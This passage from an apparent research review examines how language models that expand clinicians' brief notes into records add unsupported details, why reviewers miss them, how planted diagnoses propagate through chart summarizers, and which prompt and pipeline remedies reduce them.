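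Some indirect support comes from speech recognition, an older technology whose mistakes are easier to spot. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, so the reader notices it. Errors in a language model's draft are rarely so obvious. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of error differ in other ways too, but it shows that human review can work very well when mistakes are visible.

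### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this bias in medicine, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

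| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them the whole time, so they did not lack evidence. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right.

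The word "automation" may overstate the machine's role. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate regardless of its label. A human assistant's draft might therefore mislead reviewers in some of the same ways, although an assistant who was in the room would have less reason to invent things.

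Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough protection. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given suggestions with serious mistakes inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

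All of these experiments concern diagnosis, where a physician can work out the right answer from the case. Medical knowledge helps much less in deciding whether a child practised with a straw. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. If that applies to records, reviewers will defer most on the details the scratch note leaves out, which are also the details a model has to invent.

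### Twenty physicians and 18 drafted replies

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* that more closely resembles signing off a draft. It is separate from Biro's comparison of two scribes. The drafts were replies to patient messages sent through a clinic's website, not records. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* both describe the method and results.

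The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician went through 18 patient messages with an AI-generated reply to each, and could edit the reply before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained significant errors:

- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
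- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft. On average, a physician missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four of those who missed its error had edited the draft.

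Afterwards, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Most of these physicians had just sent several serious errors to fictitious patients, so clinic staff's satisfaction with a tool isn't good evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

These results may not transfer directly to records. None of the four errors was an invented fact about the patient, and a physician could have caught all of them with the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge. Inventions in a record should be harder to catch. On the other hand, these physicians had never met the patients and knew that nobody would come to harm. They might read more carefully before signing a record about someone they had just examined. Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment didn't measure how many of the same mistakes,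 such as missing the ketoacidosis, they would have made when writing alone.

The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of missing content and about the same share of incorrect content, according to published figures on human reviewers that Fox and colleagues collected for their study of LLM judges. LLM judges, by contrast, do much worse on omissions than on incorrect content.

### Rare errors and falling vigilance

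Biro and colleagues suggest that reviewers missed errors partly because most of the drafts were good. Fourteen of the 18 had no planted error, and people pay less attention to a system that is usually right.

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers may miss fabricated content partly because it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for target objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Hallucinations in scribe notes can be about that rare. Asgari and colleagues found them in 1.47% of sentences, so a reviewer would read about 67 sound sentences for each hallucinated one.

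Reading a record differs from scanning a suitcase, and nobody has yet measured how the catch rate for invented statements depends on their frequency. Rarity also can't explain most of the missed errors in the messages, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If rarity does matter, reviewers in a clinic might do worse than the 20 physicians did. A better model could then make each remaining error harder to catch, although the total number of errors in signed records would probably still fall.

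### What editing figures can and can't show

Scribe vendors can count how many words clinicians change, although hospitals can't easily count the errors those clinicians miss. Taylor and colleagues obtained these counts for 960 of the 7,545 notes from their pilot in California. The vendor counted every word a physician added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

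These numbers do not show whether the drafts were good or whether the physicians read them. One draft in the pilot wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Deleting a sentence of four or five words can remove an error that serious while changing only about 1% of a 400-word note. A physician who adds 100 words to a 300-word draft changes 25% of the final note, but may not have read the original 300 words.

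Of the specialties in the pilot, ear, nose and throat physicians rewrote the most, changing a median of 34.4% of words across 21 notes. Yet they gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed for errors. The two samples may not contain the same notes, but these physicians were evidently changing a lot of text that they considered safe, perhaps because they prefer a particular writing style. Across the whole pilot, physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, but they left only 14.9% of drafts unchanged.

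The average share of words that individual physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician at the low end might have stopped reading, or might have simple cases and speak clearly into the microphone. A careful reader also leaves a note unchanged when the draft is right.

Taylor and colleagues propose tracking these figures over time, which seems a better use for them. If one physician's edits drop from 10% of words to 1% within a few months while the rate stays the same for colleagues using the same software, somebody should ask why. Finding out would still require comparing some of that physician's signed notes with the recordings.

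### When people look for errors

Reviewers do much better when finding errors is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 radiology reports with deliberate omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Radiologists found about four in five errors, and did so again in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. In that second study, doctors from other specialties found fewer, and people without medical training found fewer than half. The best radiologist caught 89% of added content, compared with 53% for the model DeepSeek-R1, so people can recognize text that doesn't belong.

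Bedi and colleagues tested review under conditions closer to those for an AI-drafted record. Three clinicians compared model-written summaries with the source conversations or hospital notes, highlighted important content that was missing, and edited the summaries. The model had made the errors itself, and another model, GPT-5, had labelled them beforehand. In the 38 reviews without automatic flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and changed or removed 47% of the unsupported sentences. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, far more than most clinicians can give to a routine note.

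| Study | What people reviewed | Their task | Errors they dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies to patients | Answer the messages | About a third of faulty drafts |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries, with the source | Mark missing content and edit | 50% of omissions, 47% of unsupported sentences |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiology reports with planted errors | Find errors | 89% for senior radiologists, 80% for other radiologists and trainees |
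| *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports* | Radiology reports | Find errors | 78–80% for radiologists, 66% for other doctors, 38% for non-physicians |

The catch rate falls as the task gets closer to ordinary work. But the type of error also changes from row to row, and a spelling mistake or a switch from left to right is visible in the text itself, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the task. The 47% may be too high, because one of the clinicians in that study reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change unsupported sentences even if no one noticed them. All three clinicians also co-authored the study and knew what it was about, which may have raised the figure further. But the 47% may be too low if GPT-5 labelled sentences unsupported that a clinician would reasonably let stand.

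Reviewers differ widely in how many omissions they catch, so a good average gives little protection to a patient whose record goes to a weak reviewer. The three clinicians highlighted 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words in reports and individually caught between 42% and 92% of them.

Reviewers can also notice an invention and decide that it doesn't matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged the errors in radiology reports to which researchers had added up to seven mistakes. They logged 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted mistakes and 4.2 in those with five to seven, but only three errors in 32 readings of clean reports, so they were noticing a good share of the mistakes. However, they graded 71% of the hallucinations as clinically insignificant, although the researchers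 had meant every planted error to be significant. A busy clinician might judge an invented detail, such as the purpose of the summer visit, the same way and leave it in.

### Reviewers who were in the room

Clinicians who attended the visit can check a note against their memory of it, which none of the reviewers in the table could do. Taylor's physicians, the KidsAbility therapist who rejected "has anxiety" and the psychiatrist in Dubai who rejected "euphoric" all caught errors this way. Any explanation of why reviewers miss errors has to allow for the many they catch. But these reports can't show how many errors the clinicians missed, because a survey counts only the ones they noticed.

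This advantage shrinks as the reviewer's memory fades. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study usually assessed a draft on the day of the visit, but a quarter of their assessments came more than 21 hours later, and Taylor and colleagues list the delay as a possible source of bias. A therapist who sees six children in a day and writes in the evening has to remember which details belong to which child's lunch. Invented details are typical, so a sentence such as "remained calm throughout" may well match a real memory of a different child. Reading the draft could also change the therapist's memory of the session, which would make a later check less independent.

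Some evidence also suggests that clinicians don't simply absorb what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians whose consultations were assisted by the chatbot with those of physicians whose consultations weren't. A program that tried to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and treatment plans and test orders didn't differ significantly either. The researchers conclude that the physicians weren't directly adopting the model's text. But these physicians wrote their own notes after meeting the patient, whereas someone who signs a finished draft adopts any text they don't remove or change.

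No study found so far isolates the effect of fluency when a model expands brief notes. An experiment would need to have clinicians review records of their own sessions, half in rough fragments and half in polished prose, with the same invented details in both. If they caught the same number in each, the misses would have to come from how plausible the details are, how rarely they appear, or how well clinicians remember the sessions, and making drafts look rougher wouldn't help.

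### Regulators and the signature

Official guidance on AI scribes relies heavily on review by clinicians. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) covers 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Clinician review is the central safeguard in the 13 that deal directly with AI scribes or AI-generated records, though the documents use it for different purposes. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, promises patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". The Australasian Institute of Digital Health says the clinician must confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". The Medical Council of New Zealand says a doctor's registration "cannot be transferred" to an AI system.

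Great Britain's exemption of summarizing scribes from its medical device rules relies on the same assumption, although Atiku reports that NHS England's April 2025 guidance treated such products as likely to be medical devices. If reviewers miss many errors, the exemption is poorly justified.

Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the way authorities treat a model's text as provisional until a clinician approves it, and as the clinician's own from then on. The term doesn't imply deceit. Doctors have long worked this way, correcting typed dictation and letters that others drafted. According to Atiku, the difference now is that a generated draft can be fluent, structured and clinically plausible, with errors that don't look like typing mistakes.

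NHS England warns of "overreliance or automation bias", and a Welsh health board warns that an AI scribe can confuse "does" with "does not". Testers in south-west England found errors in the summaries of every product they tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned one version's typical mistakes may therefore be looking for the wrong ones a few months later.

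Atiku mainly criticizes the guidance for assigning the duty to check without specifying how to carry it out. Few of the documents about scribes state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. The professional standards also don't specify whether the clinician should compare the draft with memory, the transcript, the audio or something else. If the review is rushed, Atiku argues, the signature mainly moves responsibility for the error onto the clinician, after the vendor and the organization have already made the draft look routine. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by requiring software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Even with this control, a clinician could approve the text without reading it closely.

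Atiku coded the documents alone. The study also covers what the documents require, not what happens in clinics, so some organizations may well protect review time without a regulator telling them to. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half a day for someone with 20 patients. That is a lot of time to set aside when many clinics bought a scribe mainly to save time on paperwork.

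## What happens once an unsupported claim is in the record

Once a clinician signs a record, an unsupported claim in it becomes harder to find. While the drinking-cup record was a draft, anyone could check its reason for the summer visit against the scratch note. Once it is signed, the record becomes a source. If a colleague or a model repeats the invented reason in a report for the school, the report will be faithful to the record, and a checker will mark the claim as supported.

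The later readers increasingly include language models that summarize charts. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what such a model does with a doubtful diagnosis that another model has put there. (Liu and Nguyen also worked on the study of reworded hospital notes described earlier.)

### Planting a diagnosis in a chart

The researchers used the charts of 300 hospital admissions, one per patient, from MIMIC-III, a research collection of American hospital records that predates language models. The summarizing model's task was to write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, which tells the next clinicians what happened during the stay. The experiment went as follows:

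1. The researchers chose a diagnosis that didn't appear in the patient's chart. A "related" diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and an "unrelated" one rarely does.
2. A model called Qwen reworded one passage in one note without changing its meaning. This produced the control chart.
3. Qwen then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as a possibility that the team had neither confirmed nor ruled out. This produced the altered chart.
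4. A second model summarized both charts.
5. An LLM judge labelled the diagnosis in each summary as confirmed, possible or absent.

The propagation rate is the share of pairs in which the summary of the altered chart mentions the diagnosis and the summary of the control chart doesn't:

π = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*(altered) × [1 − *m*(control)]

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *m* is 1 if a summary mentions the diagnosis as confirmed or possible and 0 if it doesn't. If 30 of 100 summaries of altered charts mention the diagnosis, and the control summary also mentions it in five of those pairs, the rate is 25%.

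The main summarizing model, a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma 4, passed on 24.6% of related diagnoses and 16.1% of unrelated ones. The difference between those two rates wasn't statistically significant. Five other models gave a wide range:

| Summarizing model | Related diagnoses passed on | Unrelated diagnoses passed on | Rated accuracy on unaltered charts (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
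| Gemma 4 26B (main model) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries also passed on the most planted diagnoses. A better summarizer may pick up more of what is in the chart, including the parts that shouldn't be there. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama 4 Scout doesn't fit it well. But if the pattern holds, a better summarizer won't solve the problem, because the errors are already in the chart it summarizes.

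The wording of the planted claim also seems to matter. When a different model wrote the insertions, the main model passed on only 10.2% of related diagnoses and 8.3% of unrelated ones. That model typically added five or six words, whereas Qwen added 16. Among insertions of 7 to 12 words, the main model passed on nearly the same share from each writer (13.5% and 14.3%). Length could therefore explain the difference, though Liu and colleagues call this explanation suggestive because the groups were small. If it is right, a model that expands a stray fragment into a full sentence also makes the fragment more likely to appear in the next document.

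### Still hedged, and still a problem

The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis tentative. No model presented it as confirmed in more than 0.6% of pairs, or about one pair in each affected group. The prompt probably helped, since it included an instruction to hedge whatever the notes hedged. But the models Du and colleagues tested dropped hedges far more often under a similar instruction, so the choice of models or the measurement method may matter too.

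A hedged diagnosis can still do harm, because clinicians order tests to rule out possibilities. The experiment also covers only claims that started out hedged. If a therapist's "anxious" became "has anxiety" in the record, there is no hedge for the next model to preserve. Later models would probably repeat such claims at least as often as hedged ones.

Standard quality scores didn't reveal the problem, so a hospital that monitored its summarizer with them would miss it. The researchers compared the paired summaries on two measures of similarity to the clinician's own summary and on an LLM judge's ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall usability. Of 70 comparisons across the models, only two showed a difference distinguishable from zero, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

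One of the researchers, a clinician, then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries from the main model without knowing which came from the altered chart. The clinician and the LLM judge agreed on whether the diagnosis had propagated in 22 of them. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses overcalls, meaning open possibilities that the chart didn't support. Most of the other ten were reasonable for the patient. The researchers had checked that each diagnosis was absent by searching the chart for its official billing title and a list of synonyms, so they could miss a condition recorded under another name.

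The headline rates, including the 24.6%, may partly reflect legitimate inference or noise. If a chart already pointed to a condition, a model might by chance mention it in only one of the two summaries. The formula counts the pair as propagation if the mention is in the summary from the altered version, but subtracts nothing if it is in the other.

Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls did reach the summary, though, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Seven in 14 isn't an estimate of how often genuine overcalls propagate, because the researchers chose half the sample from pairs in which the judge had found propagation.

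### Charts that fill up with AI summaries

AI-written text can affect later summaries even when nobody plants an error in it. In a separate experiment on the same 300 admissions, Liu and colleagues had Qwen summarize the notes so far and inserted its summaries into the chart until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the words. At 25%, a 3,000-word chart gains 1,000 words. For comparison, the researchers filled the same places with equally long passages copied from the earlier human notes, or with standard boilerplate.

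AI summaries made the final hospital-course section worse, and the effect grew as more were added. Copied text and boilerplate made little difference. When AI summaries made up half the chart, the final text's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with random copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than with boilerplate. The effect appeared in all seven models in this test, including Qwen when it read its own notes. It was modest, at about half the variation between two runs on the same chart.

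The problem seems to come from what the AI summaries contained rather than their writing style. When Qwen reworded the copied human notes and kept their content, the final text was about as good as with the originals. At 25%, the AI summaries led the main model to make about four more claims per summary than copied notes did, and the share of claims that the clinician's own summary supported fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share that contradicted the clinician's summary barely changed, so much of the drop may come from extra detail, some of it true, that the clinician had chosen to leave out.

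Each inserted summary was based only on the original notes, not on an earlier AI summary, so the experiment covers one round of copying. It can't show whether errors build up over several rounds, as they might in a chart that clinicians maintain with AI for years. The models were also fairly small, because the rules for the data required the researchers to run them on their own computers.

None of these charts began as scratch notes. But the result should carry over better than scribe error rates do to charts that did, because a model summarizing a signed record cannot see what the record was written from.

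### What clinicians report from live systems

Researchers don't plant errors in working clinics, so the evidence from clinics depends on what people notice. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that physicians in a large American hospital system typed into a scribe made by Abridge. The data cover 50,123 visits by 470 physicians between June 2024 and October 2025.

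Physicians left 467 written comments, on fewer than 1% of visits. The researchers set aside 77 that had nothing to do with safety, such as praise and unfinished sentences, and used software to group the remaining 390 by similarity. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), was about medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and invented details. Another 37 (9.5%) were about statements credited to the wrong person or mistakes about who was in the room. Some physicians complained that the scribe recorded conditions the patient didn't have, or filled the Assessment and Plan with issues nobody had discussed.

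These percentages reflect who commented as much as how the scribe performed. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any comment, and one left 151, nearly a third of the total. The second largest group of comments, with 67, is about sleep medicine and appears to come mostly from a single specialist. The sleep group remained when the researchers limited each physician to ten comments.

Dai and colleagues also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some praised the notes as accurate and in need of little editing. Others described invented diagnoses, examination findings, symptoms, dates and billing details. The researchers treat the responses as a signal that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are, since a physician may fix an error without reporting it.

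If the person who wrote the record misses an unsupported claim, it stays there and comes to light only if a later reader notices it. Sometimes that reader is the patient, as with the woman in Gefen's report who found invented drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England has found these errors and that 27 AI scribe products are in use. A patient can spot a drug they have never taken, but is less likely to question an examination finding or a diagnosis listed as possible.

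### An immigration agent's report

The best-documented case outside health care resembles the expansion of brief notes much more closely than any scribe's work does. In autumn 2025, journalists, protesters and clergy in Chicago sued the US government over federal immigration agents' use of force against them. Judge Sara Ellis of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois compared the agents' written reports with their body-camera video. In a footnote to her opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), she noted that one video showed an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a report from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. She added that if agents write their use-of-force reports this way, it "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

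The video became public a few days later. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Bodycam footage from Operation Midway Blitz released* (2025), the agent was typing on a phone in the passenger seat of a car, and one message was "Long format like yesterday's." ChatGPT returned a first-person account by an officer with more than six years' experience who had seen a man "loitering while seated in a vehicle" and had "initiated a consensual encounter".

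In American law, a police encounter is "consensual" if the person is free to leave. Officers need no suspicion to speak to someone in such an encounter, but they do need grounds to detain someone. If the agent's sentence didn't state that the man was free to go, the model supplied a legal conclusion, much as a clinical model might supply a diagnosis. It isn't possible to tell from the visible text whether this happened. ChatGPT's reply also mentioned documents that the agent had provided, so some of the details may have come from those.

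The footnote proves less than some headlines suggested. Ellis didn't identify any false statement that came from ChatGPT, and the part of the account that the Chicago Tribune quotes describes an approach to a parked car, not a use of force. Her wider findings are also disputed. WTTW News' *Border Patrol Chief Greg Bovino, Federal Agents Repeatedly Lied* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security insisted that events she found agents had lied about did happen. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (March 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated her order as overbroad and probably moot, and warned that future cases shouldn't adopt her findings without more detailed analysis. The video shows an agent using ChatGPT this way, so that fact doesn't depend on her findings.

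### Why evidence raises the cost

Many people later read such a report. FindLaw's copy of the opinion sets out the rules at Customs and Border Protection, one of the agencies involved. An agent must file a report within 24 hours of using force and complete it within 72. An internal office then investigates, and a review board considers the case. Reports can also be used in sworn evidence. One official, who had been out with that agency's agents only four or five times during the operation, based much of a sworn declaration on their reports. Ellis decided that she couldn't rely on the declaration. Nothing shows that the ChatGPT account was among those reports, but an invented detail could reach a court the same way, under the name of someone who never saw the event.

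A brief sentence also tends to leave out the officer's perspective, which is what the court most needs. American courts judge whether force was justified largely from that perspective (Lauer, 2025, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*), and a photograph doesn't record what the officer feared or noticed. Ian Adams, a criminologist whom Lauer interviewed, said that giving a model one sentence and a few pictures amounts to "begging it to make up facts".

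In a clinic, someone who doubts a recorded diagnosis can often examine the patient again or order another test, but a court can't rerun an arrest or a therapy session. It has to decide from what people wrote and remember, and witnesses often reread their own reports before they testify. An officer or therapist who rereads a report a year later may come to remember a detail that the model invented, and then repeat it honestly under oath.

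Even a trivial invention can damage a record's credibility if someone disproves it. Ellis wrote that "every minor inconsistency adds up" until it becomes hard to believe almost anything a party says. Suppose a model adds to a therapist's record that a child "remained calm throughout", and a teacher testifies that the child cried. The other side's lawyer can then ask why anyone should believe the rest of the record, including the observations the therapist really made.

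The Chicago reports could be compared with video, but therapy sessions are rarely filmed and therapists seldom keep their scratch notes. A therapist whose record is challenged may therefore have no evidence of which sentences were their own.

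## Ways to keep the record within the notes

An unsupported claim is easiest to stop before anyone signs the record, while the person who wrote the notes still remembers the session. A clinic can change the prompt, the steps the software follows, what the reviewer sees, or the notes themselves. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on transcripts or existing documents. Writing fuller notes is the only one that therapists have tried with real brief notes.

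| Remedy | What it changes | What the tests started from |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid additions and allow "not documented" | The prompt | Transcripts and short reference texts |
| Extract facts, then write only from them | The software's steps | Transcripts |
| Ask the author for missing details | The source | Transcripts, with a simulated clinician |
| Link each claim to its source | What the reviewer sees | Existing documents and charts |
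| Flag unsupported claims before sign-off | What the reviewer sees | Transcripts, charts and articles |
| Write fuller notes | The source | Brief notes, with no controlled comparison |

### One note written three ways

Suppose a therapist jots down: "Mum: avoids scissors at home. Tried loop scissors, cut 2 lines. ?tired. Loan pair. Review 4 wks." (Loop scissors spring open by themselves, so the child only has to squeeze.) A model could turn this made-up note into any of these records:

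| Heading | Fully expanded | Strictly literal | With marked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Mother reports that the child avoids scissors at home because they are frustrating. | Mother reports that the child avoids scissors at home. | Mother reports that the child avoids scissors at home. |
| Objective | With minimal prompting, the child cut along two lines using loop scissors. | Tried loop scissors. Cut two lines. | The child tried loop scissors and cut two lines. [Help needed: not recorded] |
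| Assessment | Fatigue limits the child's scissor skills. | Possibly tired. | The child was possibly tired. [Therapist's view of scissor skills: not recorded] |
| Plan | Loop scissors loaned to family for daily practice. Review in four weeks to assess progress. | Loan pair. Review in four weeks. | Loan a pair of loop scissors. [Done, or still to do?] Review in four weeks. |

The expanded record reads best, but it adds the frustration, the minimal prompting, the daily practice and the purpose of the review. It also presents a guess about tiredness as the cause of the difficulty, and describes a loan that may still need arranging as completed.

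The literal record avoids all this but is barely more useful than the note. A colleague can't tell whether the family has the scissors. The record also omits a harmless inference, since "pair" obviously means loop scissors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* criticizes strict standards for producing records without clinical reasoning. That criticism fits this version well, although the therapist's reasoning isn't in the note either.

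Marking gaps keeps the record readable and faithful to the notes, but it leaves the therapist with questions to answer. If the model marked every empty field in a long template, the therapist would soon stop reading the marks, so it should mark only the gaps that a later reader will need filled. It should mark them "not recorded" rather than "not done", because the therapist may have checked something without writing it down, and "not done" would add a claim that the notes don't support.

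The closest test of the literal approach used sparse hospital data rather than scratch notes. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) describes software that writes notes from coded records and rejects drafts that go beyond them. A physician who reviewed a few of the accepted notes found them readable and well supported, but often as sparse as the data, with no added examination findings or reasoning. A model can evidently stay within a sparse source if software rejects drafts that go beyond it.

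### Instructions that allow a gap

The simplest remedy is a prompt that forbids additions and tells the model what to write instead. A one-sentence instruction of this kind removed most of the gap-filling in Mohammadi's tests. Asgari and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from medicine. They revised their company's prompts over a series of experiments with 25 notes each.

In Experiment 3, the prompt warned that every decision was "life or death", banned anything not in the transcript, and told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where it had no information. Experiment 8 kept the ban and the placeholder but dropped the warning. It added a SOAP template describing what belongs under each heading, and let the model list a problem's status as "unknown". It also had style rules, including one that limited examination findings to signs, not symptoms.

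| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: ban and placeholder | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: the same, with a detailed template and "unknown" | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list the facts first, then write | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The first two prompts both banned additions, so the ban can't explain the improvement between them. Several things changed at once, and a drop from four major hallucinations to one could be chance. The drop in omissions is more convincing, and suggests that a strict prompt doesn't have to make a model leave things out if the template also specifies what to include.

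A second series of experiments, which produced notes in a structured format for British primary-care software, had similar results. Between Experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54, while total hallucinations fell only from four to three. The revised prompt added style rules and limited the note to four headings.

Other changes increased errors. Experiment 16, which used a new method for filling in a custom template, produced more major hallucinations and minor omissions than Experiment 8. Even Experiment 8 had slightly more hallucinations than the company's original prompt, though most were minor. A clinic that edits its prompt therefore has to test the output again, even if the new wording looks safer.

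Some of the prompt wording in Experiment 8 would also cause problems with brief notes. The prompt tells the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" when information is missing, but also to leave out any section that has no information, which hides the gap. It also tells the model to "always document if drug allergies are present or not", which works if the clinician asked about allergies. If a scratch note doesn't mention them, the note supports neither answer, so the prompt has to allow a third, such as "not mentioned".

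A model that has to fill in the allergy field may write in a penicillin allergy. In an NHS England project described in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o created fictional patients and almost always gave them one. The developers had to choose the allergies themselves, at realistic national rates, and supply them in the prompt.

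Specific bans may work better than general ones. A prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) lists stock phrases that a model must not add to the Plan unless someone discussed them, such as "continue to monitor" and a follow-up in a set number of weeks. The prompt classifies plausible but undiscussed management advice as a fabrication, not a reasonable inference. Such a rule suits the Plan, where Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations more often than under any other heading. A similar rule might have stopped Copilot from giving the summer visit a purpose.

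Liu and colleagues' prompt also restricts interpretation. The model must not add any diagnosis, causal explanation or degree of certainty that isn't in the notes, and it must keep every hedge. This would rule out changing "anxious" to "has anxiety". But in their chart experiment, AI summaries written with this prompt still made later summaries worse, perhaps because a ban on additions doesn't stop a model from including true but unnecessary detail.

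### Extracting facts before writing

In Experiment 5, Asgari and colleagues tried to reduce embellishment by having the model list the facts first and then write only from that list. The results were far worse than in Experiment 3. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29, and the researchers considered the method too poor to pursue.

This is likely because the writing step depends on the list, so any fact that the first step misreads or drops stays wrong or missing. Short facts also lose context, such as who said something or whether it was only a suggestion, and the model may guess at that context when it writes the prose. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model might do better.

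Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues (2025), in *FactsR*, describe a more careful version. They work for Corti, which sells the system. It works as follows:

1. During the consultation, a model reads the latest stretch of the transcript and proposes facts.
2. A second model checks each fact against that stretch, and a third rewrites the ones that fail.
3. The clinician can delete facts or add new ones.
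4. After the consultation, a model writes the note from the final list.

The test used 57 mock British consultations. Completeness is the share of the clinician's own note that the generated note covers. Conciseness is the share of the generated note that also appears in the clinician's note. Groundedness, the measure closest to faithfulness, is the share of the generated note's statements that the transcript supports.

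| Note written from | Completeness | Conciseness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 80.2% | 85.1% | 97.1% |
| Extracted facts | 81.4% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Facts after simulated deletions | 82.1% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Facts after simulated deletions and additions | 93.1% | 94.8% | 91.4% |

Writing from extracted facts with FactsR increased the share of statements without support in the transcript from 2.9% to 7.8%, although the paper's subtitle calls it "a safer method". The model that matched statements to the transcript may have mislabelled some of these. Hansen and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the clinicians' own notes had the same share of unsupported statements. That is a weak defence, because a clinician can add something true that nobody said aloud, and a model working only from the transcript can't.

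In this test, software edited the list of facts in place of a clinician. It deleted facts that were missing from the clinician's note and added facts that were in the note but not on the list, averaging 6.3 deletions and 4.1 additions. Completeness was then scored against the same note, so it was almost certain to rise. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

Both tests used transcripts, whereas a scratch note is already close to a list of facts, so extracting the facts again mostly adds another chance to misread one. The third step is the part worth borrowing, because a therapist could confirm or correct a short list before the model turns it into prose.

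### Asking the author

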